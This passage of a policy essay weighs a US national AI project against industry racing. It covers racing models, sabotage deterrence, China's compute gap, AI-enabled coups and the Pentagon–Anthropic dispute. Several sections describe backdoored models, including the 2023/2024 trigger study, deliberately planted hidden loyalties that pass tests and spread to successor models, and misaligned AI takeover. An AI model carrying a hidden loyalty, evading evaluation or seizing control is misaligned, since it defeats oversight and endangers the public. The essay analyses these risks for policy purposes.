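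These features could carry over to an AI programme, and some proposed safeguards borrow from nuclear practice. But objective quality evidence would be hard to obtain. A shipyard can X-ray a weld, whereas METR, in its 2026 reviews, found no test that could confidently rule out hidden misalignment in a leading company's models. A programme that required such evidence before training a more capable system might have to wait a long time. SUBSAFE was also created only after 129 people had died, and an AI programme might not have the chance to improve its safeguards after a disaster.

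### Two state AI programmes that fell short

Two state AI programmes suggest that states do not always move as fast as they did in the nuclear cases, even when they badly want a technology. Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and could understand and translate ordinary language. Eight large companies lent researchers to a central institute in Tokyo, and the government spent about ¥54 billion ($400 million) over ten years.

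The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Its engineers built experimental machines with hundreds of processors that drew more than 100 million logical conclusions a second, roughly the speed they had aimed for. The machines still could not hold a conversation or translate well, and ordinary commercial computers were improving so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

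Fear of the Japanese project helped persuade the US Congress to fund the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of about $1 billion. DARPA promised a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage battles. The vehicle could follow roads at low speed but had trouble with shadows and changes in light, and DARPA dropped it in the late 1980s. In 1987 a new manager cut much of the AI funding because he thought the methods would not lead to real intelligence.

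DARPA's money produced useful research in parallel computing and robotics. Related work led to a planning program that helped the US military move equipment for the 1991 Gulf War, and officials said its savings repaid decades of AI funding. But the initiative did not come close to general machine intelligence, and more money in the 1980s might not have changed that, because nobody knew how to build it.

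Both programmes are evidence against assuming that state control speeds up development. They are weaker evidence about a programme in 2026, because developers now have methods that reliably make models more capable, and a state could take over companies that already use them. The budgets were also tiny by current standards. DARPA spent about $100 million a year, while the Apollo-sized programme that Berg and Ho imagined would spend $244 billion. The Fifth Generation's reliance on logic programming still supports the objection that a merged project tries too few approaches.

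### How far the comparison holds

No complete list of dangerous state programmes exists, so nobody can calculate how often they go wrong. Writers remember disasters and famous successes, and leave out many uneventful programmes. Secrecy can make the record look safer than it was, because some accidents may still be unknown. Private ownership does not guarantee safety either. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. The useful comparisons are between similar programmes under different institutions, such as the American and Soviet reactor fleets, but even those differ in money, engineering and culture.

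War explains only part of this record. The decision to continue after the ignition scare depended on the fear of a German bomb, and few peacetime governments would accept such an argument. But Slotin's death, the Hanford release and the Sverdlovsk leak all happened in peacetime. Officials who believe they are in a race can behave much as they would in a war, and many supporters of a national AI project already describe AI as a race with China.

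The largest difference is in what the builders could calculate. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, but they knew enough physics to choose the worst possible value and show that the reaction would still die out. Nuclear physicists could also be badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was expected to yield four to six megatons but produced about fourteen, according to a 1954 account, the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it added greatly to the explosion. LA-602's closing caveat had allowed for this kind of omission. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

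AI developers cannot yet make even a worst-case calculation like the one in LA-602, because they have no laws comparable to those of physics for predicting how training shapes a model's goals. A government official who asked for one before approving a training run would get test results and expert opinions instead, and would have to decide without knowing how large the safety margin was.

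## Would a national project make an international race more dangerous?

The United States started the Manhattan Project largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had learned that Germany was not close to building one, but the project continued and tested its bomb the following summer.

Some researchers think the main danger of a government-run AI programme comes from what other governments believe about it and how they respond, more than from the programme's own speed. China could respond to an American project by speeding up, cutting its own safety work, stealing the model or attacking the data centres. Even a slow and careful project could provoke this if Beijing thought its purpose was to dominate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, 2026), Frelinger and Mueller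 trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. This expectation could be dangerous even if it is wrong, because governments act on what they believe.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) illustrate this with an example in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence if they built one. They also see a 20 per cent chance that, if they hold back, China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to put the United States at its mercy. Leaders who care above all about national survival, and think these outcomes equally bad, will go ahead. If they put the second chance at 5 per cent, they will wait. Their decision changes because their view of China has changed, although the technology is equally dangerous in both cases.

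### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this kind of reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

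c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions slow a team down, so a weak team can beat a strong one by taking fewer of them. The AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. The losers' precautions make no difference.

For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.2. A less capable team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.2 scores 0.3 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if the more capable team had won.

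The maximum capability µ sets how much ability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, teams usually differ too much in ability for one to catch up by dropping precautions. When µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, and the one that takes the fewest precautions wins.

The model also includes enmity, *e*, which is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

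Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. They began with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

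s = µ / (e × n)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n). If µ is at least as large as e × n, every team takes full precautions. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80 per cent.

The results change when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut precautions and strong ones keep more of them. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the best team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second-best. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, at which the second team would have to drop all its precautions just to catch up. If the leader were any safer, the second team could win by taking fewer precautions.

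These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. This result surprised Armstrong and colleagues. More teams usually mean more danger, except when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, with µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and about 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams gamble and five teams are seldom all weak.

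### What merging companies does in the model

A national project that merged the American companies would reduce the number of teams, which Armstrong and his co-authors thought was usually helpful. In their model, if four American companies and one Chinese company were racing with an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, merging the four would cut the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent.

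But governments may mind losing more than companies do, because a company that comes second can still sell its product, while a government might expect to lose its independence. In the formula, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 give a product of 2, and so do two governments with an enmity of 1, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent in both cases. If the two governments' spies found out how capable each side was, the chance would rise to 67 per cent. A merger meant to reduce racing could therefore increase it, if it turned a commercial contest into a contest between states.

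The model is too simple to give real probabilities. It assumes that any team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough, whereas METR's 2026 reviews suggest that no developer knows how to guarantee safety at any speed. It also assumes that teams gain no capability by merging, though pooling American chips might put a real project about half a year ahead. Every team in the model feels the same enmity towards every other, so it can't represent American companies that trust each other more than they trust China.

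Of the model's findings, the one about ignorance probably applies least well to real governments. Teams in the model don't know their rivals' capabilities, but they do know the range of possible capabilities and the odds of each, and they calculate calmly. Officials who can't see into a foreign programme may assume the worst. The model also ends when one team wins, so it leaves out the possibility that the losers steal the winner's AI or bomb its data centres.

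### A lead that leaves time to pause

A leading team can take more precautions the further ahead it is, which supports the case for a faster American project. Forethought similarly argued that a project far enough ahead of China would have time to pause in the dangerous period before superintelligence, so going faster now might mean less racing later.

The danger depends on whether a national project would still lengthen the American lead once China responded. Merging the American companies might prompt China to merge its own, and China might do it more efficiently. If each country gained six months from pooling its chips, the lead would be no longer than before. Both would reach the dangerous period six months earlier, with six months less safety research behind them. That would be worse than no merger, unless the national projects were much more careful than the companies they replaced.

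China could also try to slow the American project, and Forethought gives a blockade of Taiwan as an example. A theft of the model weights could wipe out a year's lead overnight. Even if the lead survived, a government that had promised to beat China might refuse to pause.

In December 2024, Forethought's best guess was that centralizing American AI development would probably intensify the race between the United States and China without making an American win much more likely. It held this view tentatively and said it could be wrong if merging the American projects went surprisingly well or if China lacked the compute to compete. Estimates of China's compute have since become more detailed.

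Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build what he called a healthy lead and use part of it for safety work. He also expected the US government to use its strength to set up an international safety regime. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he seemed to assume China would let this happen. They argue that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China's government or overthrow it without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety work, since it has promised global AI dominance and shown little concern for alignment.

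### Whether rivals would sabotage the project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence before it succeeded. If every state understood this, they reasoned, none would try. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because they thought it would invite such sabotage.

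A state could escalate its attacks in steps, first secretly spoiling a rival's training runs, then moving to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted the two governments to keep the arrangement stable by communicating, distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

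Deterrence needs a line that everyone can recognise. Hendrycks later suggested drawing it at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected that the fleet would take months to produce a superintelligence and that rivals would be able to see the fleet and disrupt it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt frontier AI development, doubted that this line would work. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the theory against seven conditions for deterrence, such as a clear line that rivals can monitor, a believable threat, and harm that outweighs the prize. It argues that AI research becomes automated gradually, so a government could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks between March and October 2026, without any particular month standing out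 as the time to attack.

MIRI also argues that sabotage would do little more than delay a project. Developers who find that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing at a slower pace. A few months' delay matters little to a state that expects to dominate the world. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten much more than its data centres, which could start a wider war.

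Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the three philosophers and political scientists who wrote the "triple risk" paper, reached a similar view in an earlier one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could slow AI progress but is unlikely to stop it permanently. It adds that if projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, the threat of missiles would be the only deterrent left.

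Another weakness is that governments may misjudge a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a rival's chips and data centres are an unreliable guide, because a breakthrough can also come from a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that it had trained cheaply. A government could also overestimate its rival. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Knowing that the other might attack on suspicion alone would give each side a reason to strike first. A victim might not know who was responsible, because attacks on AI projects are much harder to trace than nuclear ones, as Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

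*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the theory by arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It argues that states will be tempted to sabotage rival projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so governments should try to make that threat part of a stable arrangement. This answers critics who blame the theory for encouraging attacks. However, it gives supporters of a national project little reassurance. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states will be tempted to sabotage, and their critics are right that the arrangement would be unstable, a national project would provoke attacks that nobody could control.

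A national project would also make it easier for a rival to decide whether to attack. Several companies with paying customers and scattered data centres look like an ordinary industry, and a foreign government would struggle to tell which of them threatened its survival. A single project at a guarded site, set up by an act of Congress to beat China, would be easier to monitor, and its purpose would be clearer. Katzke and Futerman point out that it would also be easier to strike.

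Cyber sabotage seems likely in a serious race, since China and the United States already spy on each other and a covert attack is easy to deny. Missile strikes are much less likely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with another nuclear power over something that looks harmless, and they think many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

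Some RAND analysts would rather make a rival's success less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI ecosystem resilient enough to withstand the transition to AGI. They draw on the steps that calmed the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as putting missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not destroy in a surprise attack, so neither side had to fire first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. Resilience would help whether or not a state ran the programme, though it would protect less well against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

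### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that these lead to the opposite conclusion. The case depends on superintelligence giving the first state that has it a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the power to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces. It also depends on governments understanding this and putting their own survival first. Otherwise, the United States could let China go first and catch up later.

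If both assumptions hold, China will see an American project as a threat to its existence and will have good reason to steal from it or attack it. Losing control of the AI would also be far more dangerous, because an AI that could overpower every foreign military could presumably overpower its own country's as well. Loss of control would be more likely too, because one state can pull decisively ahead only if AI improves too quickly for anyone else to respond, and the project's own safety researchers would have just as little time. Even an AI that obeyed its makers would give them the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over other countries.

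Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they reject all three. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race. The United States might try to hide the project, but its data centres and power use would be too large to conceal. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

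This argument is strong against anyone who is certain of both assumptions, but most governments are not. A Chinese leader who thought there was a one in five chance that superintelligence would be decisive might spend heavily on AI and still refuse to risk a nuclear war over it. Katzke and Futerman's three cases leave out this partly convinced leader, who seems the most likely kind in 2026. The argument gets stronger as evidence for the assumptions grows, because anything that persuaded the US government to launch a project would probably also persuade the Chinese government to fear it.

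They also argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back provided the other does too. In their example, a state gets the following values:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap*, read in the usual order, gives 2 to a side that holds back while its rival races and 0 to a side that races while its rival holds back. Holding back would then always be the better choice, which contradicts the paper's description of the game, so the two values are swapped here. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth (about 11 per cent). With these values, a treaty would need only modest inspections, because each side would need only slight confidence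 that the other would hold back.

The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing while the rival holds back. If a leader valued that outcome at 12 instead, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because they think the winner would probably face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner put it high because he expected a democratic winner to keep the world free. Much of the argument about racing is a disagreement over this value, which neither side can measure.

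### How each government reads the other

Rendall and his co-authors say that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also doubt that the United States has consistently behaved as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under certain conditions. This evidence concerns public behaviour, which might well look the same if a government had a secret project. But if Rendall and his co-authors are right, an American project founded to beat China to superintelligence could help to start a race between them.

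The American and Chinese governments could easily misread each other. The House committees described Chinese AI companies as increasingly answering to Beijing, though funding companies and owning shares in them is not the same as directing their research. An official in Beijing could make a similar case about the United States. A congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the original Manhattan Project. The Pentagon threatened to use a Cold War law against Anthropic, and the director of national intelligence now helps lead a task force on "super intelligence".

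None of this amounts to a secret national programme, and neither do the Chinese shareholdings. Outsiders can only guess how Chinese leaders interpret it. But an intelligence officer whose job is to avoid missing a threat would find plenty to report on either side, and if there were a real national project, those reports would no longer have an innocent explanation.

### The gap between the two countries in late 2026

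China is much further behind in computing power than in model quality. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

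A site with 7 per cent of another's capacity is about 14 times smaller, a gap equal to nearly two years of growth if the compute used for the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year. The estimate compares two sites and is weak evidence of either country's total capacity, but the size of a country's largest site strongly affects how large its largest training run can be.

The gap between released models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. The gap seems to be wider in hacking ability. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the leaders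 by six to seven months. Both comparisons leave out stronger models that American companies have built but not released, so China's true lag is probably longer than either estimate.

A three-month lead would allow only a short pause. METR's outside review of Anthropic's risk report came out 14 weeks after the date the report covered, so one such review could use up the whole lead. A successful merger might add about six months to the lead if China did not respond. That would be enough time to investigate a worrying model seriously, but perhaps not to fix any problems found.

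A national project might also widen the gap by keeping its best model offline, which would stop Chinese developers from training on the model's outputs. But China would then have a stronger reason to steal the weights.

The shortage of chips supports the exception Forethought allowed for. If China can't gather enough compute to keep up, merging its companies will help it less, and the American lead might grow. But the shortage also weakens one reason for an American project, because American companies already have the larger data centres without a national project.

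A national project could also make China more likely to turn to sabotage. If Chinese leaders judge the race by the quality of released models, they may think they can still win and so have less reason to attack. If they judge it by data centres, they may conclude that they will lose unless they stop the American project early. In the second case, the United States would have more time for safety, but China would have a stronger motive to prevent it from using that time.

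## Is concentrated power a greater danger than an accident?

In most of the accidents that safety researchers worry about, an AI does something its operators don't want. A government project could also be dangerous if its AI did exactly what its operators told it to, because they could use it to take power from everyone else. Better alignment would not prevent this and might even make it easier, since people planning to seize power need an AI that reliably follows their orders.

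Katzke and Futerman counted concentrated power among the dangers of winning an AI race. Other researchers think it is the main reason not to merge AI companies into one national project, whatever China does.

### How one project would gather power

Forethought examined what would change if a single Western AGI project replaced several. The merged project would have more chips, researchers and money than any one company, and nobody else in the West would have similar AI.

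If there were only one AI project, fewer people could expose its wrongdoing. An engineer at a competing laboratory knows how to train a frontier model, can test a rival's product for odd behaviour, and has a commercial reason to publish the results. Without competitors, most people with that skill would work for the project itself. Journalists and opposition politicians would still want to expose wrongdoing but would seldom have the expertise. The project would also have less reason to prove that its AI served the public rather than its makers, because customers could not go elsewhere.

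People outside the project would probably get worse AI too. Companies sell their best models because they would otherwise lose customers to competitors, but a monopoly could keep its best model for itself and the government. This would matter much more with future AI than with today's chatbots. If government lawyers could do a year's work overnight, and the people suing the government had to rely on a much older model, the government would win more often even though the courts stayed open.

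The project would also have closer ties to the president. Forethought expects the US government to work closely with AI developers in any case, but a president has limited time and can pay more attention to one project than to five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the state would become less independent of each other. With a single project that the president follows closely, an illegal plan would need the help of only one organisation, rather than several companies that could each refuse.

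Forethought thinks these changes would make a coup in the United States more likely, and possibly a permanent dictatorship. Even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in how society develops. Its best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad" for this reason, but it calls the guess very uncertain and the whole analysis a rough research note. It is more confident that nobody should be sure centralizing would be good.

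It also lists ways it could be wrong. Governments might be unable to secure several projects against theft, or to regulate a race between them. Somebody might design a single project with safeguards that last. The danger from misaligned AI might also outweigh the danger from concentrated power. Forethought's researchers doubted this but had not modelled it, and they put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many others in the field estimate.

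Whether a merger is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose, for illustration, that a merger would cut the risk of a misaligned AI taking over by a fifth, and that a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad. For someone who puts the takeover risk at 10 per cent, the merger removes 2 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 points to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 50 per cent should favour the merger if it adds anything less than 10 points. These two people could therefore disagree about centralization even if they agreed completely about how governments behave. Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce the takeover risk much at all, and if that is right, neither of them has a good reason to support one.

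### How a few people could seize power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the risk of a coup more closely in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also published by Forethought. They describe three ways advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

AI could help a leader seize power by replacing people who could refuse orders. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some officers later testified that they had ignored orders to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and the lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law. If AI systems that obeyed only the president had been doing the soldiers' work, nobody would have been there to refuse. A government could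 replace its staff with AI without planning to seize power, because AI was cheaper or because a rival's army had done the same.

Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more consistently than frightened young soldiers. The danger therefore depends on who decides which orders the AI will refuse, and on whether a leader can secretly change those rules.

The second way is a hidden loyalty, also called a secret loyalty, where someone deliberately builds a model to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone. The model might work normally for years as a military planner and then help that person or group during a coup. An insider could create the loyalty by adding examples to the training data or by altering the training code. Once AI does most of a laboratory's research, such a model could also pass the loyalty on to the models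 it helps to train.

Ordinary misalignment is an accident, but someone who deliberately gives a model a hidden loyalty can design it to pass the tests. Some evidence suggests that tests and retraining can fail against this. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, their trigger was crude, and a useful hidden loyalty would require the model to judge for itself when to act and how to avoid suspicion, which is much harder to build.

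The third way is exclusive access to the best AI, which would let one person set thousands of copies to work on hacking, propaganda, weapons design or planning the coup itself. The head of an AI project could reassign half its computing power to this work without telling anyone, whereas an official relying on a large human staff would have to recruit people and keep them quiet. If AI were improving quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough to overwhelm everyone else.

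Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments use regulation and purchasing contracts to make developers forbid their models from helping with coups, check models and training data for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and bar officials from using government AI for party advantage. In their view, no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armed forces should buy their AI from more than one supplier. The paper advises against centralizing AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, in which case the project's designers should plan for the possibility of a coup.

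All of this is a forecast, since no AI in 2026 could replace an army's staff and nobody has staged such a coup. The argument also assumes that AI will mostly obey whoever controls it, so people who expect alignment to fail have more reason to worry about accidents. But a coup could also cause an accident. Plotters would have to put AI in charge of weapons and computer networks, and they could not ask many people to supervise it without revealing the plot. A misaligned AI would then have an unusually good opportunity to take control itself.

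### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Contracts that forbid dangerous uses got a real test in 2026, when Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic had until then been a willing military supplier. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

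Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, which it thought was incompatible with democratic values, and fully autonomous weapons, for which it did not consider current AI reliable enough. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD.

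The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide how the military could use Anthropic's AI. Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Anthropic replied that such decisions were the military's job and that the company's exceptions covered only two broad areas of use.

Anthropic had reason to want more than a promise to obey the law. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, which they regard as legal. An AI could combine millions of such records into a profile of almost anyone. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required appropriate human judgment over the use of force but did not ban such weapons. The department can also rewrite the directive.

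In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the terms, and Amodei refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, as it had threatened, and went further. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and contractors were to stop doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

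Parloff (2026) explains in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that Anthropic's San Francisco lawsuit dealt with a military supply chain statute and with free speech. Its other lawsuit, in Washington, concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic early in the case. Two weeks later, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against courts managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

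The government also changed its explanation of the risk. It first claimed Anthropic had an "operational veto" over Claude, meaning the company could interfere with the model after the Pentagon installed it. According to an Anthropic court filing quoted by Law & Crime, the government later abandoned this claim. It said instead that Anthropic might secretly build limits into future models before delivery, and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

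In her final ruling in August, Lin called the government's evidence "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She permanently blocked the measures before her, but the Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes this as the difference between rejecting a supplier's terms and punishing the supplier for them.

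The Washington court upheld the other designation in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This resembles the fear of a hidden loyalty, with the company as the suspected plotter and the military as the victim. Katsas needed only to find the fear reasonable, so his ruling is not evidence that Anthropic had tampered with anything.

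By October the Pentagon had largely finished replacing Claude. The 180 days ended on 2 September, but nine days later *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials still had classified work to move. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, attributes the delay to the number of systems that used Claude and adds that the Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

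Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, said the change had no operational impact. Palantir's military software had relied on Claude, so he had a reason to describe the switch as smooth.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed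 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A company that accepts the consequences can keep its own limits, but it cannot impose them on the state. Anthropic kept both exceptions, and the Pentagon got its AI elsewhere within about seven months. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" applied to AI contracts in general, so the replacement suppliers faced the same pressure. The outcome might have been harsher if Claude had been irreplaceable. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a government will probably take a harder line with a laboratory once it can't do without its model.

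The dispute is much weaker evidence about coups or mass surveillance, because nobody has shown that the Pentagon planned either of the uses Anthropic ruled out. The dispute also does not show that Anthropic's limits worked while they were in force, since a company can see little of how the military uses a model on a classified network. The courts ruled on purchasing law and retaliation, and did not decide whether a company should be able to restrict how a military uses AI.

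### Whether companies are safer holders of power

Many people would find it strange to trust a chief executive more than an elected president. Voters can remove a president, courts can overrule one, and newspapers can demand government records, but nobody outside a company elects its managers. Executives could also stage a coup. Davidson and his co-authors worry about company leaders planting hidden loyalties in AI systems as well as about presidents misusing their powers.

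This is a good reason to regulate companies, but it doesn't show that a merger would be safer. A merger would put the AI and the powers of the state under the same leadership, and elections protect people only if leaders keep holding them. Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 and closed its Congress two years later with the army's support. If he had needed the agreement of several independent suppliers, any of them could have refused or gone to the press.

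Separate companies may be less independent than they look. According to the Cairo Review article, laboratories need the government's help with chips, electricity and permits. It also reports that several executives believe officials now expect early access to new models, although the official scheme is voluntary. The companies also depend on a few cloud providers. Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned officials about a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 shortly before the government restricted the model. A president who could pressure every laboratory and its cloud provider would have much of the control that a merger offers.

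The benefit of having several companies therefore depends on whether they can refuse government demands and survive. Anthropic could, but other executives may have learned from its experience to give in sooner.

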